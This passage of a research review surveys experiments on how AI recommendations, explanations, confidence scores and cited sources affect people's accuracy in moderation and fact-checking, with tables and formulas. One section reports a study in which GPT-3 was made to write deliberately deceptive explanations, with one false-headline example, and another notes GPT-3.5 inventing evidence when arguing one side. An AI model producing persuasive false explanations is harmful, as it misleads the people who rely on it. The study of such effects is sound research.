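Both illegal posts in a feed broke the same law, so people who saw the correct help first had already seen the right answer and could reuse it when the wrong help appeared. This probably raised accuracy under wrong help in both groups, and it may have raised it more for people who had read several arguments about that law. Real users rarely get correct advice on a nearly identical post just beforehand.

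Participants could also have narrowed a long list of provisions to two or three candidates by comparing the quality of the arguments. The researchers wrote full arguments for the provisions that mattered to the experiment, and often used weak or placeholder text for the others. A real system might shortlist options too, but the right provision wouldn't always be among them.

The participants were ordinary users, which is appropriate for testing a reporting form. Professional moderators know their policy far better and might reject near-miss errors without help. The researchers also excluded people who reported harmless posts, so the experiment provides very little evidence about false reports, which waste a platform's time and can lead to an innocent user's post being removed.

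### Hiding the verdict or adding the arguments

The two-sided format left out the recommended answer and added arguments about the alternatives. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, separated the effects of these two changes in an experiment on house prices.

In one study, 302 people judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price, using six features such as age and location. Each person judged 12 houses, and the model was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third saw evidence on all three prices, also without the prediction.

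| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Gave a different answer when the model was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

Hiding the prediction accounted for nearly all of the reduction in over-reliance. It also made people miss many of the model's right answers, partly because they couldn't tell which answer the evidence supported. Showing evidence on all three prices recovered most of those right answers. Something similar may have happened with the illegal posts, but that experiment had no group that saw the AI's reason without its recommendation.

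A recommendation can also change the kind of mistakes people make without changing the number. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people in the UK to do word puzzles, judging whether a theme was present among 16 words. The AI was right 70% of the time. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present.

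Benk and Miller measured this threshold with a formula from signal detection theory:

c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes people found, F is the share of absent themes they wrongly reported, and Z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A higher c means people want more evidence before reporting a theme. The estimated baseline c was 1.16. A recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference.

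For someone with a moderate ability to tell real themes from false ones (Z(H) − Z(F) = 1), a drop from 1.16 to 0.82 would mean finding 37% of the real themes instead of 25%, and wrongly reporting 9% of the absent ones instead of 5%. With a similar shift, moderators would catch more violations but also remove more harmless posts. People without help were already strongly inclined to say no, and the recommendations moved them closer to treating yes and no alike. Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias", but whether it is an improvement depends on which kind of mistake is worse.

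### When one option is plainly right

Presenting both sides can create false balance, since an argument against a plainly correct answer can make it look doubtful. Le and colleagues' results give this some support. People rejected right answers 24.4% of the time when they saw evidence on every price, compared with 17.8% when they saw a prediction. Even if everyone who avoided one of the model's wrong answers had found the right one, showing all the evidence would have lowered accuracy if the model was right more than about 76% of the time.

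Language models can easily create false balance because they can write an argument for almost anything, as GPT-3 did when it argued for both verdicts on the same tweet. The prompt template for the reporting experiment asked for at least one argument on each side and for texts of roughly equal length. This format makes the options easy to compare, but it gives weak arguments as much space as strong ones.

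Miller's approach doesn't require this kind of equality. A system can drop unlikely options, and it can show how strong each piece of evidence is. Le and colleagues did the latter with a measure called weight of evidence:

weight = log[P(feature | option is right) / P(feature | option is wrong)]

If 60% of low-priced houses are old, compared with 20% of the others, being old has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a low price. If the percentages were reversed, the weight would be −1.1. If old houses were equally common in both groups, the weight would be zero, and the system could leave age out. Arguments written by a language model don't come with weights like these.

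Precise weights can still mislead. For one house in Le and colleagues' experiment, all the evidence favoured a medium price and some of it counted strongly against a high one, but the correct price was high. In a follow-up where people explained their choices, everyone who saw this evidence chose medium. They had no other way to check the price. People reporting an illegal post could compare the arguments with the post, which may be why so many resisted arguments that favoured the wrong law.

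### Whether the extra reading pays

| | Recommendation | Evidence on several options |
|---|---|---|
| *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, per post | 204 s | 236 s |
| Benk and Miller, per puzzle | 28.9 s | 48.5 s |
| Kornowicz, per person assessed | 41.2 s, or 57.2 s with evidence | 51.7 s |
| Le and colleagues, whole task | 17.9 min | 18.1 min |

The extra time ranged from almost nothing to about 20 seconds on a puzzle and 32 seconds on an illegal post. The 32-second delay is less certain, because it was barely statistically significant in one test (p = 0.0498) and fell just short of significance in another (p = 0.064).

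Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from offering people evidence for and against. In the study, 375 participants estimated how likely various Germans were to earn more than the median income, based on 20 facts about each. Participants who could open the evidence took about ten seconds longer than those who saw only the model's estimate. Their answers were the least accurate on average, though the differences between groups weren't significant. Only 62.6% opened the evidence in every round, even though they assessed just four people and could earn a bonus of up to £6.

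The number of options may explain part of the difference between these results. Kornowicz's task had only two possible answers, and people had surely thought of both. Someone looking through a long list of criminal offences could easily overlook the right one, so they can learn something new from an argument for it. Deciding whether to keep or remove a post is more like Kornowicz's task, while deciding which rule it breaks is more like choosing from the list of offences.

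An extra ten seconds per post would also slow a moderation queue considerably, since the Snapchat moderators spent only 18 seconds on a post in total. An extra 32 seconds is easier to justify for reports of illegal content, which take several minutes each. If the AI is right 70% of the time, reviewers using the two-sided format would judge about 51 more reports correctly per 1,000 and spend almost nine more hours doing so, or a little over ten minutes for each additional correct decision.

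The researchers suggest saving the two-sided format for cases where the model is uncertain or the user disagrees with it. If the model were right on only half of those cases, each extra correct report would take less than five minutes. This depends on the model being uncertain when it is wrong, but it may be confident when it makes near-misses, the kind of error that the format corrected best.

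## Explanations, confidence scores and sources in fact-checking

Reviewers can often look up whether a sentence is true, whereas deciding whether a post is hateful takes judgement. Fact-checking tools can therefore show reviewers sources to read for themselves, which most moderation tools can't. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared search results and quotations with an AI system's reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The search results and quotations made people more accurate overall. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the verdict was right, but made them much less accurate when it was wrong.

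### Checking sentences written by Gemini

Raters judged the accuracy of 1,918 individual sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had given to real users. They could search the web and label a sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. The researchers counted the last three labels as inaccurate. They used the majority label from three people with special training in fact-checking as the ground truth.

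The raters in the experiments had no such training. They were crowdworkers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, and the researchers had screened them only for general competence.

The AI system was a version of Gemini trained to check facts in steps. It split the sentence into separate claims, searched the web for each one, and picked out relevant quotations. It then explained whether the quotations supported each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. A program rejected outputs whose quotations didn't appear word for word in the search results.

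To measure the system's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and threw out the badly formatted outputs. The most common verdict among the rest became the AI's verdict, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became the confidence score. For example, if 21 of the 33 remaining outputs gave the same verdict, the score would be 64%. These scores matched the system's actual accuracy fairly well.

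On the full set, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters without help were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time. The researchers wanted to know whether an AI that was wrong this often could still help people.

### What the verdict added

The researchers divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help, another saw only search results, and a third saw search results with the selected quotations. Six groups saw different combinations of the evidence with reasoning, the verdict, and the confidence score. The last group saw two full outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts.

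These are the results for three of the groups on the 280 low-confidence sentences:

| What raters saw | All sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. It means raters who saw the reasoning and verdict would have done better on those sentences by ignoring the AI. Adding a confidence score to this display made little difference. Raters were right 84% of the time when the AI was right, and still clearly over-relied on it when it was wrong.

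A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-reliance. The paper's odds ratio implies that raters' accuracy fell to about 53% when the AI was wrong. The score correctly showed low confidence, but it couldn't help much here because every sentence in this set scored between 50% and 62%. Raters saw "low" confidence each time, so they couldn't tell from the score which verdicts were wrong.

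Jain and colleagues found no significant over-reliance when raters saw only a verdict. This doesn't establish that a bare verdict is safer than one with a score, because the estimated harm was almost as large in some conditions without significant over-reliance. The harm from showing reasoning and a verdict together is much better established (p < 0.001).

The benefit of quotations is less certain than the harm from verdicts. Of the nine kinds of help, only quotations produced a significant improvement, and that result (p = 0.023) would not be significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons. Search results alone had almost no effect, so any benefit from quotations probably came from having the relevant passages picked out.

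The two opposing outputs didn't cause over-reliance either, but they didn't help when the AI was right. Raters averaged 64.9% accuracy with them, slightly less than raters with no help. The outputs contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and the researchers suspect that many raters ignored them.

The best display depends on how often the AI is right. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the quotations raised people's accuracy by about 7 points when the verdict was right and lowered it by about 19 points when it was wrong. People would therefore be equally accurate with either display if the AI were right about 74% of the time. On easier sentences, where the AI is right more often, people might well be more accurate with the reasoning and verdict, but the AI can also handle those sentences without a person.

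### Using confidence to divide the work

A confidence score can also determine who checks an item, as in a moderation queue, without anyone seeing the score. Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above a threshold, and human raters' verdict otherwise.

Lai and colleagues had asked crowdworkers to write keyword rules for when to trust a classifier. Here the AI's own confidence did that job.

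With T at 62%, the AI kept 1,638 of the 1,918 sentences and was right on about 92% of them. The other 280 went to people. A majority vote of several people's ratings was right on 71.3% of these sentences, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Overall accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for the majority vote alone.

That is about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI would have produced alone. Each sentence had about 5.5 human ratings, and raters averaged 25 an hour, so the 280 sentences took roughly 60 hours. Each extra correct verdict took about two hours of rating, which may be worthwhile for checking a medical claim but probably not for a routine moderation queue.

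The rule works only if people are more accurate than the AI on the items they receive. A well-calibrated score makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since items that are hard for the AI may be even harder for people. Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold and measured the result on the same sentences, so the benefit could be smaller on new ones. It probably isn't an accident of choosing 62%, though, because the rule beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds.

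The combined accuracy was 89.3% in the first experiment and 91.3% in a later one, when raters had quotations and search results. The later experiment was open to people who had already taken part, so its raters had more practice. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the increase came from the quotations.

In a further round, the researchers tested raters with and without help at the same time. The combined accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations, so practice had apparently removed most of the benefit. On the low-confidence sentences, individual raters without help were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3%, while those who saw everything, including the verdict and confidence score, were right 70.0% of the time. Unnecessary help wastes experienced raters' time, and a persuasive wrong verdict can lower their accuracy.

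Paying people for accuracy didn't stop the AI's errors from misleading them. In a separate test, raters who got at least 80% of their answers right earned a bonus equal to an hour's pay. On sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. But among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on these sentences than those who worked unaided.

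### Explanations against encyclopedia passages

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had already compared how explanations and sources affect people's checking of claims, using an older model. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true, with 20 claims each. The claims came from a game in which people used Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. Each claim needed at least two sentences from Wikipedia to verify, and half were true.

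One group saw only the claim. Another could also read ten paragraphs, averaging 188 words each, that a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia. A third saw GPT-3.5's verdict and the explanation it had written from the same paragraphs. The remaining groups saw either two explanations, one for each possible verdict, or both the paragraphs and the single explanation.

| What people saw | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
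|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% |
| Ten paragraphs and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

The columns refer to the single explanation's verdict, even for groups that didn't see it. Overall, people were about as accurate with explanations (74%) as with paragraphs (73%), and less accurate with the claim alone (59%). But they took 1.01 minutes per claim with an explanation and 2.53 minutes with the paragraphs. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that the wrong ones seldom made them hesitate.

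Si and colleagues conclude that reading the passages is more reliable than reading the model's explanation, but that depends on how often the model is right. Compared with people who read the passages, those who read an explanation were 8 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. At these rates, the two methods would be equally accurate if the model were right about 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right on 78% of the claims, so explanations were at least as accurate in this study and saved about 25 hours per 1,000 claims.

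If the model were right on only 60% of the claims, people who read the paragraphs would judge about 28 more claims correctly per 1,000. The reading would still take those 25 hours, or about 54 minutes for each additional correct answer. This assumes that people would respond to right and wrong explanations as they did in the experiment.

Showing people explanations for both answers corrected much of the over-reliance, but made them less accurate when the single explanation would have been right. People would be more accurate with both explanations than with one only if the model were right less than about 60% of the time. For reports of illegal posts, where people chose among many laws instead of two answers, that threshold was about 86%.

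GPT-3.5 could also invent evidence for the side it had to argue. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins. GPT-3.5 wrote that he ranked third when arguing for the claim and, correctly, that he ranked fifth when arguing against it. Readers who didn't know his rank had no other source to check these two confident statements against.

People were no faster with the paragraphs and the explanation together (2.7 minutes) than with the paragraphs alone (2.5 minutes). Adding the explanation seemed to help when GPT-3.5 was right and hurt when it was wrong, but neither difference was significant. With only 16 people in each group and about four wrong explanations per person, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect of combining the two.

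### Explanations written to deceive

The explanations in these experiments were meant to be correct. By contrast, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, had GPT-3 write explanations for both true and false verdicts, as Wang and colleagues had done with tweets. The 1,192 participants each judged 20 news headlines or trivia statements. They rated each one from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. Half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdicts, while others also saw explanations.

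One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American abortion provider, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The AI called the headline true and gave the deceptive explanation that the organisation was launching a bus tour to publicise its "Abortion Without Apology" campaign. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. Explanations also made people more likely to doubt true headlines when the AI called them false.

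These explanations were better than a typical model's mistakes because the researchers generated several for each statement, ranked them automatically, and checked the best ones by hand. The results show how much damage a well-chosen false explanation can do, rather than what happens each time a fact-checking system makes an error.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, but they hadn't planned this comparison in advance. The comparison is also unfair because they measured persuasiveness by how far people moved their rating. Someone who initially gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. Comparing wrong verdicts with and without explanations avoids this problem because both push people in the same direction.

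People who said they knew more about a false headline's topic were, if anything, slightly more susceptible to deceptive explanations of it. Scores on a test of whether people resist intuitive but wrong answers made no significant difference. But deceptive explanations for false headlines were less effective when their conclusion didn't follow from their premises. Someone could notice such a gap in the bus tour example, because even if the tour existed, it wouldn't show that anyone had announced "Abort-a-Palooza".

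### How a source can expose a mistake

An explanation usually repeats whatever mistake led to the verdict. If a model gets Torre's ranking wrong, the explanation will give the wrong ranking as its evidence. Reading the explanation more carefully won't reveal the error unless the reader already knows something about baseball. A league table would expose it because its ranking doesn't depend on what the model wrote.

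Sometimes an explanation contains enough information to reveal the model's mistake. One claim in Si and colleagues' experiment correctly stated that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called this false, then wrote that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx, New York. When people correctly rejected a wrong explanation, about 41% said they had noticed that it contradicted itself. Most of those who also had the Wikipedia paragraphs relied on the paragraphs instead.

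Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of explanations and sources in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight two-choice questions with help from "Theta", which they believed was an AI system. Theta was right half the time. Each of its responses gave an answer, either alone or with an explanation, three links, or both. The researchers had written the responses in advance using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

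| What Theta gave | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong | Minutes when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 1.05 |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 1.39 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 1.44 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources were more useful because they made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links raised people's accuracy when Theta was right but lost most of the links' benefit when it was wrong. Explanations with links still did better than explanations alone in both cases, so a designer who wants to keep the explanation has good reason to add links.

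Over-reliance doesn't fully explain the very low accuracy in the third column. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, so many participants probably held the wrong view before seeing Theta's answer. No group answered without Theta, so it is impossible to distinguish these participants from those Theta misled. The differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages.

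Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people were right 30.3% of the time with these, compared with 16.7% with the consistent ones. One contradictory explanation said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Because the contradictions came up naturally in only three questions, those questions may also have been easier. Most people still gave the wrong answer with the contradictory explanations, even though a simple division would have exposed the Brazil mistake.

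### When sources don't help

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source link, and people opened at least one link only about a quarter of the time. When Theta was wrong, accuracy was 37.0% among those who opened a link and 24.2% among those who had links but didn't open them. People who chose to click may have been more careful anyway, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of reading the sources.

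Clicking also can't explain the whole benefit. Links raised accuracy on Theta's wrong answers by about 8 points on average, but people opened one in only 25% of those cases. If all the improvement came from those who clicked, they would have needed an accuracy of about 51%, and they achieved 37.0%. Perhaps some people got useful hints from the web addresses, or became more careful because they could check. The experiment doesn't show which. Even people who opened an accurate page often failed to find the right answer.

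Sources can make a wrong answer seem more credible. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Several participants said the presence of links made Theta more credible. A display with three links may therefore reassure people who don't open them, much as an explanation does.

This experiment tested a favourable case, because its links were real, relevant, and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who found that AI search engines often made statements their sources didn't support, and Alkaissi and McFarlane, who found that ChatGPT invented medical references. A program can confirm that a page exists and contains a quotation, as Google DeepMind's did, but it can't as easily confirm that the page is trustworthy or that the quotation settles the claim.

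A source is also not fully independent if the AI chose it. A model can quote accurately from a page that supports its mistake and leave out one that contradicts it. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten paragraphs contained all the evidence needed for 81.5% of the claims. GPT-3.5's explanations were right 80.4% of the time when the evidence was complete and 67.6% when some was missing. People who read the paragraphs also did worse when evidence was missing, so the explanations and the sources tended to be less reliable on the same claims.

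Reading sources also takes time. Kim and colleagues found that people who opened a link spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question, compared with 1.08 minutes for those who had links but didn't open them. A Snapchat moderator could review about seven posts in 2.11 minutes. Short quotations reduce the reading, but even the raters who had them in the later Google DeepMind experiment completed only about 15 sentences an hour.

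### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

To spend that time well, people need some idea of which answers are likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge this from a model's explanations. Participants saw a model's answer to a question with its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions, and a GPT-4o model on trivia.

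To measure trust calibration, the researchers grouped answers by how confident people were in them, then compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total number. Suppose someone judges 100 answers as follows:

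| Person's confidence | Answers | Share actually right | Difference | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 60% | 30 points | 18 points |
| 60% | 40 | 50% | 10 points | 4 points |

The calibration error is 22 percentage points. The person here is overconfident in both groups, but the formula uses only the size of the difference, so underconfidence would count just as much.

Steyvers and colleagues also calculated the error for the model's internal confidence, based on the probabilities it gave to possible answers. If that error were 8 points in the example, the "calibration gap" between the person and the model would be 14 points. In the experiments, people's error was much larger than the model's. With GPT-3.5, people's error was about 29 points whether or not they said they knew the topic well.

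Someone can be well calibrated without knowing which answers are wrong. In the example, 56 of the 100 answers are right, so a person who said "56%" every time would have a calibration error of zero. To measure whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers used the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

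The models' internal confidence had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The internal confidence was therefore useful for identifying doubtful answers, but the explanations conveyed little of that information to people.

The researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, which meant including many that the models got wrong, and accuracy was only 50% to 63%. People who expected the models to do as well as usual would have looked overconfident on these questions, so calibration errors in everyday use may be smaller. The difficulty of the questions is a less convincing explanation for the low AUC, because people had plenty of right and wrong answers to tell apart.

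### Longer explanations and honest wording

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues changed the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. The shortest versions had a median of nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones 64 to 115.

People were more confident when explanations were longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word versions. Length couldn't have been a sign of a better answer, because the researchers fixed the answer before asking the model for a longer or shorter explanation. People still seem to have treated the extra text as a reason to trust the answer.

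Wording also had a strong effect. "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence and "I am sure" raised it. To simulate a system whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, the researchers analysed only the judgements where the two happened to match. Calibration and AUC both improved. The researchers did not test a finished system, and they chose the cut-offs for low, medium and high confidence using the same data, although they found that the exact values mattered little.

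Better calibration didn't lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right only 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people see which answers to doubt, but most didn't know the subject well enough to find a better one.

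If a fact-checking model always picks whichever of "true" or "false" is more likely, and its confidence is well calibrated, even its least certain verdicts have at least a 50% chance of being right. A low score therefore gives a reviewer a reason to check the verdict, but is never enough by itself to justify overturning it.

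## Whether people with explanations outperform the model alone

Reviewers who overturn a model's correct decisions can end up less accurate than the model alone. Many experiments count explanations as a success because people did better with them than without any help. But the model in these experiments was often far more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it also made them more accurate.

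### Spotting fake hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowdworkers to tell genuine TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels from fakes written by other crowdworkers. People are very bad at this task, but a simple model that gives each word a fixed weight was right 87% of the time.

Each version of the screen was tested with 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every right answer. Some participants saw highlights on the ten words with the largest weights, with darker shading for larger weights. Others saw the two most similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one fake.

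| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Model's verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Verdict and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| *Model alone* | 87.0% |

Highlights without a verdict helped only slightly. Lai and Tan suspect that this gain came from the practice examples, one of which was a fake review with "my" highlighted many times. One participant reported looking for the same pattern afterwards.

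People were more accurate when the screen gave them more reason to follow the model. They were most accurate when it included a sentence about the model's overall accuracy, even though that sentence contained no information about any particular review.

Agreement with the model explains nearly all of the gain from highlights. People who saw the model's verdict with highlights agreed with it on 78.7% of reviews and were right on 72.5%. Because the model was right 87% of the time, someone who agreed with it that often at random would be right 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71.2% of the time. These figures also imply that participants accepted about 79% of the model's right verdicts and 74% of its wrong ones, so they barely distinguished between the two.

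When Lai and Tan highlighted random words, people still agreed with the model 73.4% of the time. If they had agreed on a random 73.4% of cases, their accuracy would have been about 67%, well above the 61.9% people reached when they saw only the model's verdict. The real highlights were more persuasive than the random ones, which suggests that people got something from the words themselves. But with a model this accurate, persuading people to agree more often improves their accuracy even if they don't understand the highlights.

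The researchers also told some participants, falsely, that the model was 50% accurate. These participants followed the model more than those who saw no figure, and they were significantly more accurate. Being told that the model did no better than chance can't have improved their own judgement of hotel reviews. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times".

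Part of the problem is that readers can't easily check these highlights. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, point out that the word "Chicago" is a strong sign that a Chicago hotel review is fake. A reader who sees it highlighted has no obvious way to tell whether it is good evidence. In reviews of car products, "fit" predicts a negative review because buyers mainly mention it when something didn't fit. In Qu and colleagues' experiment with 300 people, example reviews and common phrases helped participants explain such associations. Participants shown only how many positive and negative reviews contained the word could name the right association, but they didn't find it understandable or trustworthy.

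### What it takes to beat the model

Complementary performance is impossible unless reviewers beat the model alone. By the accuracy formula from the start of the report, they do so only if they correct more wrong verdicts than the number of right verdicts they spoil:

(1 − p)·s > p·(1 − r)

On a two-label task, s is the share of wrong verdicts that reviewers overturn and 1 − r is the share of right verdicts they overturn. Rearranging gives

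s / (1 − r) > p / (1 − p)

To avoid making the results of an 87% accurate model worse, reviewers must be at least 6.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong verdict as a right one. Lai and Tan's participants who saw highlights overturned about 26% of the wrong verdicts and 21% of the right ones, a ratio of about 1.3. The required ratio rises with the model's accuracy, from 2.3 for a model that is right 70% of the time to 19 for one that is right 95% of the time.

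Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, compiled eight earlier results in which automatically generated explanations had seemed to help. In every case, the model would have done better alone. Four of the results show how large the gaps were:

| Task | People alone | People with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, later experiment | 54.6% | 74.0% | 86.3% |
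| Predicting someone's income category | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Judging nutrition | 46% | 74% | 75% |
| House prices (average error) | $331,000 | $232,000 | $200,000 |

These results show that people can benefit from a good model, but not that explanations help them catch its mistakes, since they would have done better by accepting every verdict. In the toxicity experiment with a 37.5% accurate model, people couldn't do well by deferring to it, and highlights didn't improve accuracy either.

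### Matching the model to the people

Bansal and colleagues designed an experiment in which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each had a good chance of correcting the other. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers for three tasks, with about 100 people in each condition. In two of the tasks, people decided whether a beer or book review was mostly positive or negative. In the third, they chose the most logical of four answers to questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test.

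The researchers first ran pilot studies to measure how accurate people were without help, then chose items on which the model was about as accurate. They left out ambiguous reviews so that the right answer was clear.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| People alone, in the pilot | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Model alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
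| Wrong verdicts | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Relative gain from verdict and confidence | about 9% | 2.2% | 20.1% |
| p-value for adding an explanation | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.64 |

In each task, one group had no help and another saw the model's verdict and a confidence score. The rest also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words for the reviews or a written argument of up to two sentences for the LSAT questions. After each answer, people learned whether they were right. On the reviews, they earned five cents per right answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or a dollar for accuracy above 95%. The model was 84% accurate, so copying it wouldn't earn a bonus.

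People who had the model's help scored higher than both the model and unaided people on every task. On the beer reviews, unaided people scored 82%, the model 84%, and people who saw the model's verdict and confidence 89%. These people got about 50 more answers right per 1,000 reviews than the model did. At about 17 seconds per review, 1,000 reviews took just under five hours, or about six minutes of work for each additional correct answer.

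Explanations did not measurably improve people's scores on beer reviews. People who saw highlights for the model's verdict scored 88%, one point lower than people who saw only its confidence. Based on the spread of individual scores, the effect could plausibly range from a loss of roughly 2.5 points to a gain of roughly half a point. That rules out a large benefit for these 50 reviews, but the effect could differ for others.

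The average combines two opposing effects. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Because the model is right on 84% of the reviews, a gain of one percentage point where it is right offsets a loss of about five where it is wrong.

When the model was wrong about a book review, however, people with explanations did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues think this is because most people found the model's mistakes on book reviews obvious. One participant stopped taking the model's advice after it led to two wrong answers. Another, who was judging beer reviews, made several mistakes alone and then followed the model every time. The model gave only eight wrong verdicts in each set, so the difference could easily be due to which reviews were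 included.

This experiment also differs from a moderation queue because participants got feedback after every answer, while moderators seldom find out whether they were right. Without that feedback, the two participants would have had much less reason to change how they used the advice. Such feedback is unusual in experiments too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) counts only ten studies that gave participants feedback during the main task.

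In other experiments, explanations have also failed to improve on the verdict alone. This is an easier comparison than a verdict with a confidence score, which already helps people see which verdicts to doubt. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), an AI system's predictions tended to help people choose between two options, but adding explanations gave no specific further benefit. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) found that predictions alone helped as much as predictions with explanations. Participants also did no better after the help ended than before it began, so the explanations hadn't taught them the task.

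Making an explanation easier to understand may not help people outperform the model alone. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that people who trusted the system more and found its explanations more useful were less likely to reject right advice but more likely to accept wrong advice, and the two tendencies cancelled out. These are correlations, so the explanations may not have caused either tendency.

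### Arguing for the other answer when the model is unsure

In a pilot, Bansal and colleagues noticed that highlighting the evidence for both answers seemed to reduce over-reliance, while highlighting only the evidence for the model's answer worked slightly better when the model was right. They tried to get both benefits with adaptive explanations, which always showed evidence for the model's answer and added evidence for the runner-up when the model was less confident.

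For example, a book review might open with praise and end with a complaint. If the model classified it as positive with 62.7% confidence, the screen would highlight the most positive sentence in one colour and the most negative in another. The highlighting would give someone who would otherwise stop reading after the praise a reason to look at the ending.

The researchers set the threshold at the model's median confidence, about 89%, so the 25 reviews below it came with evidence for both answers. This division was sensible because the model was wrong on seven of those reviews and on only one of the other 25.

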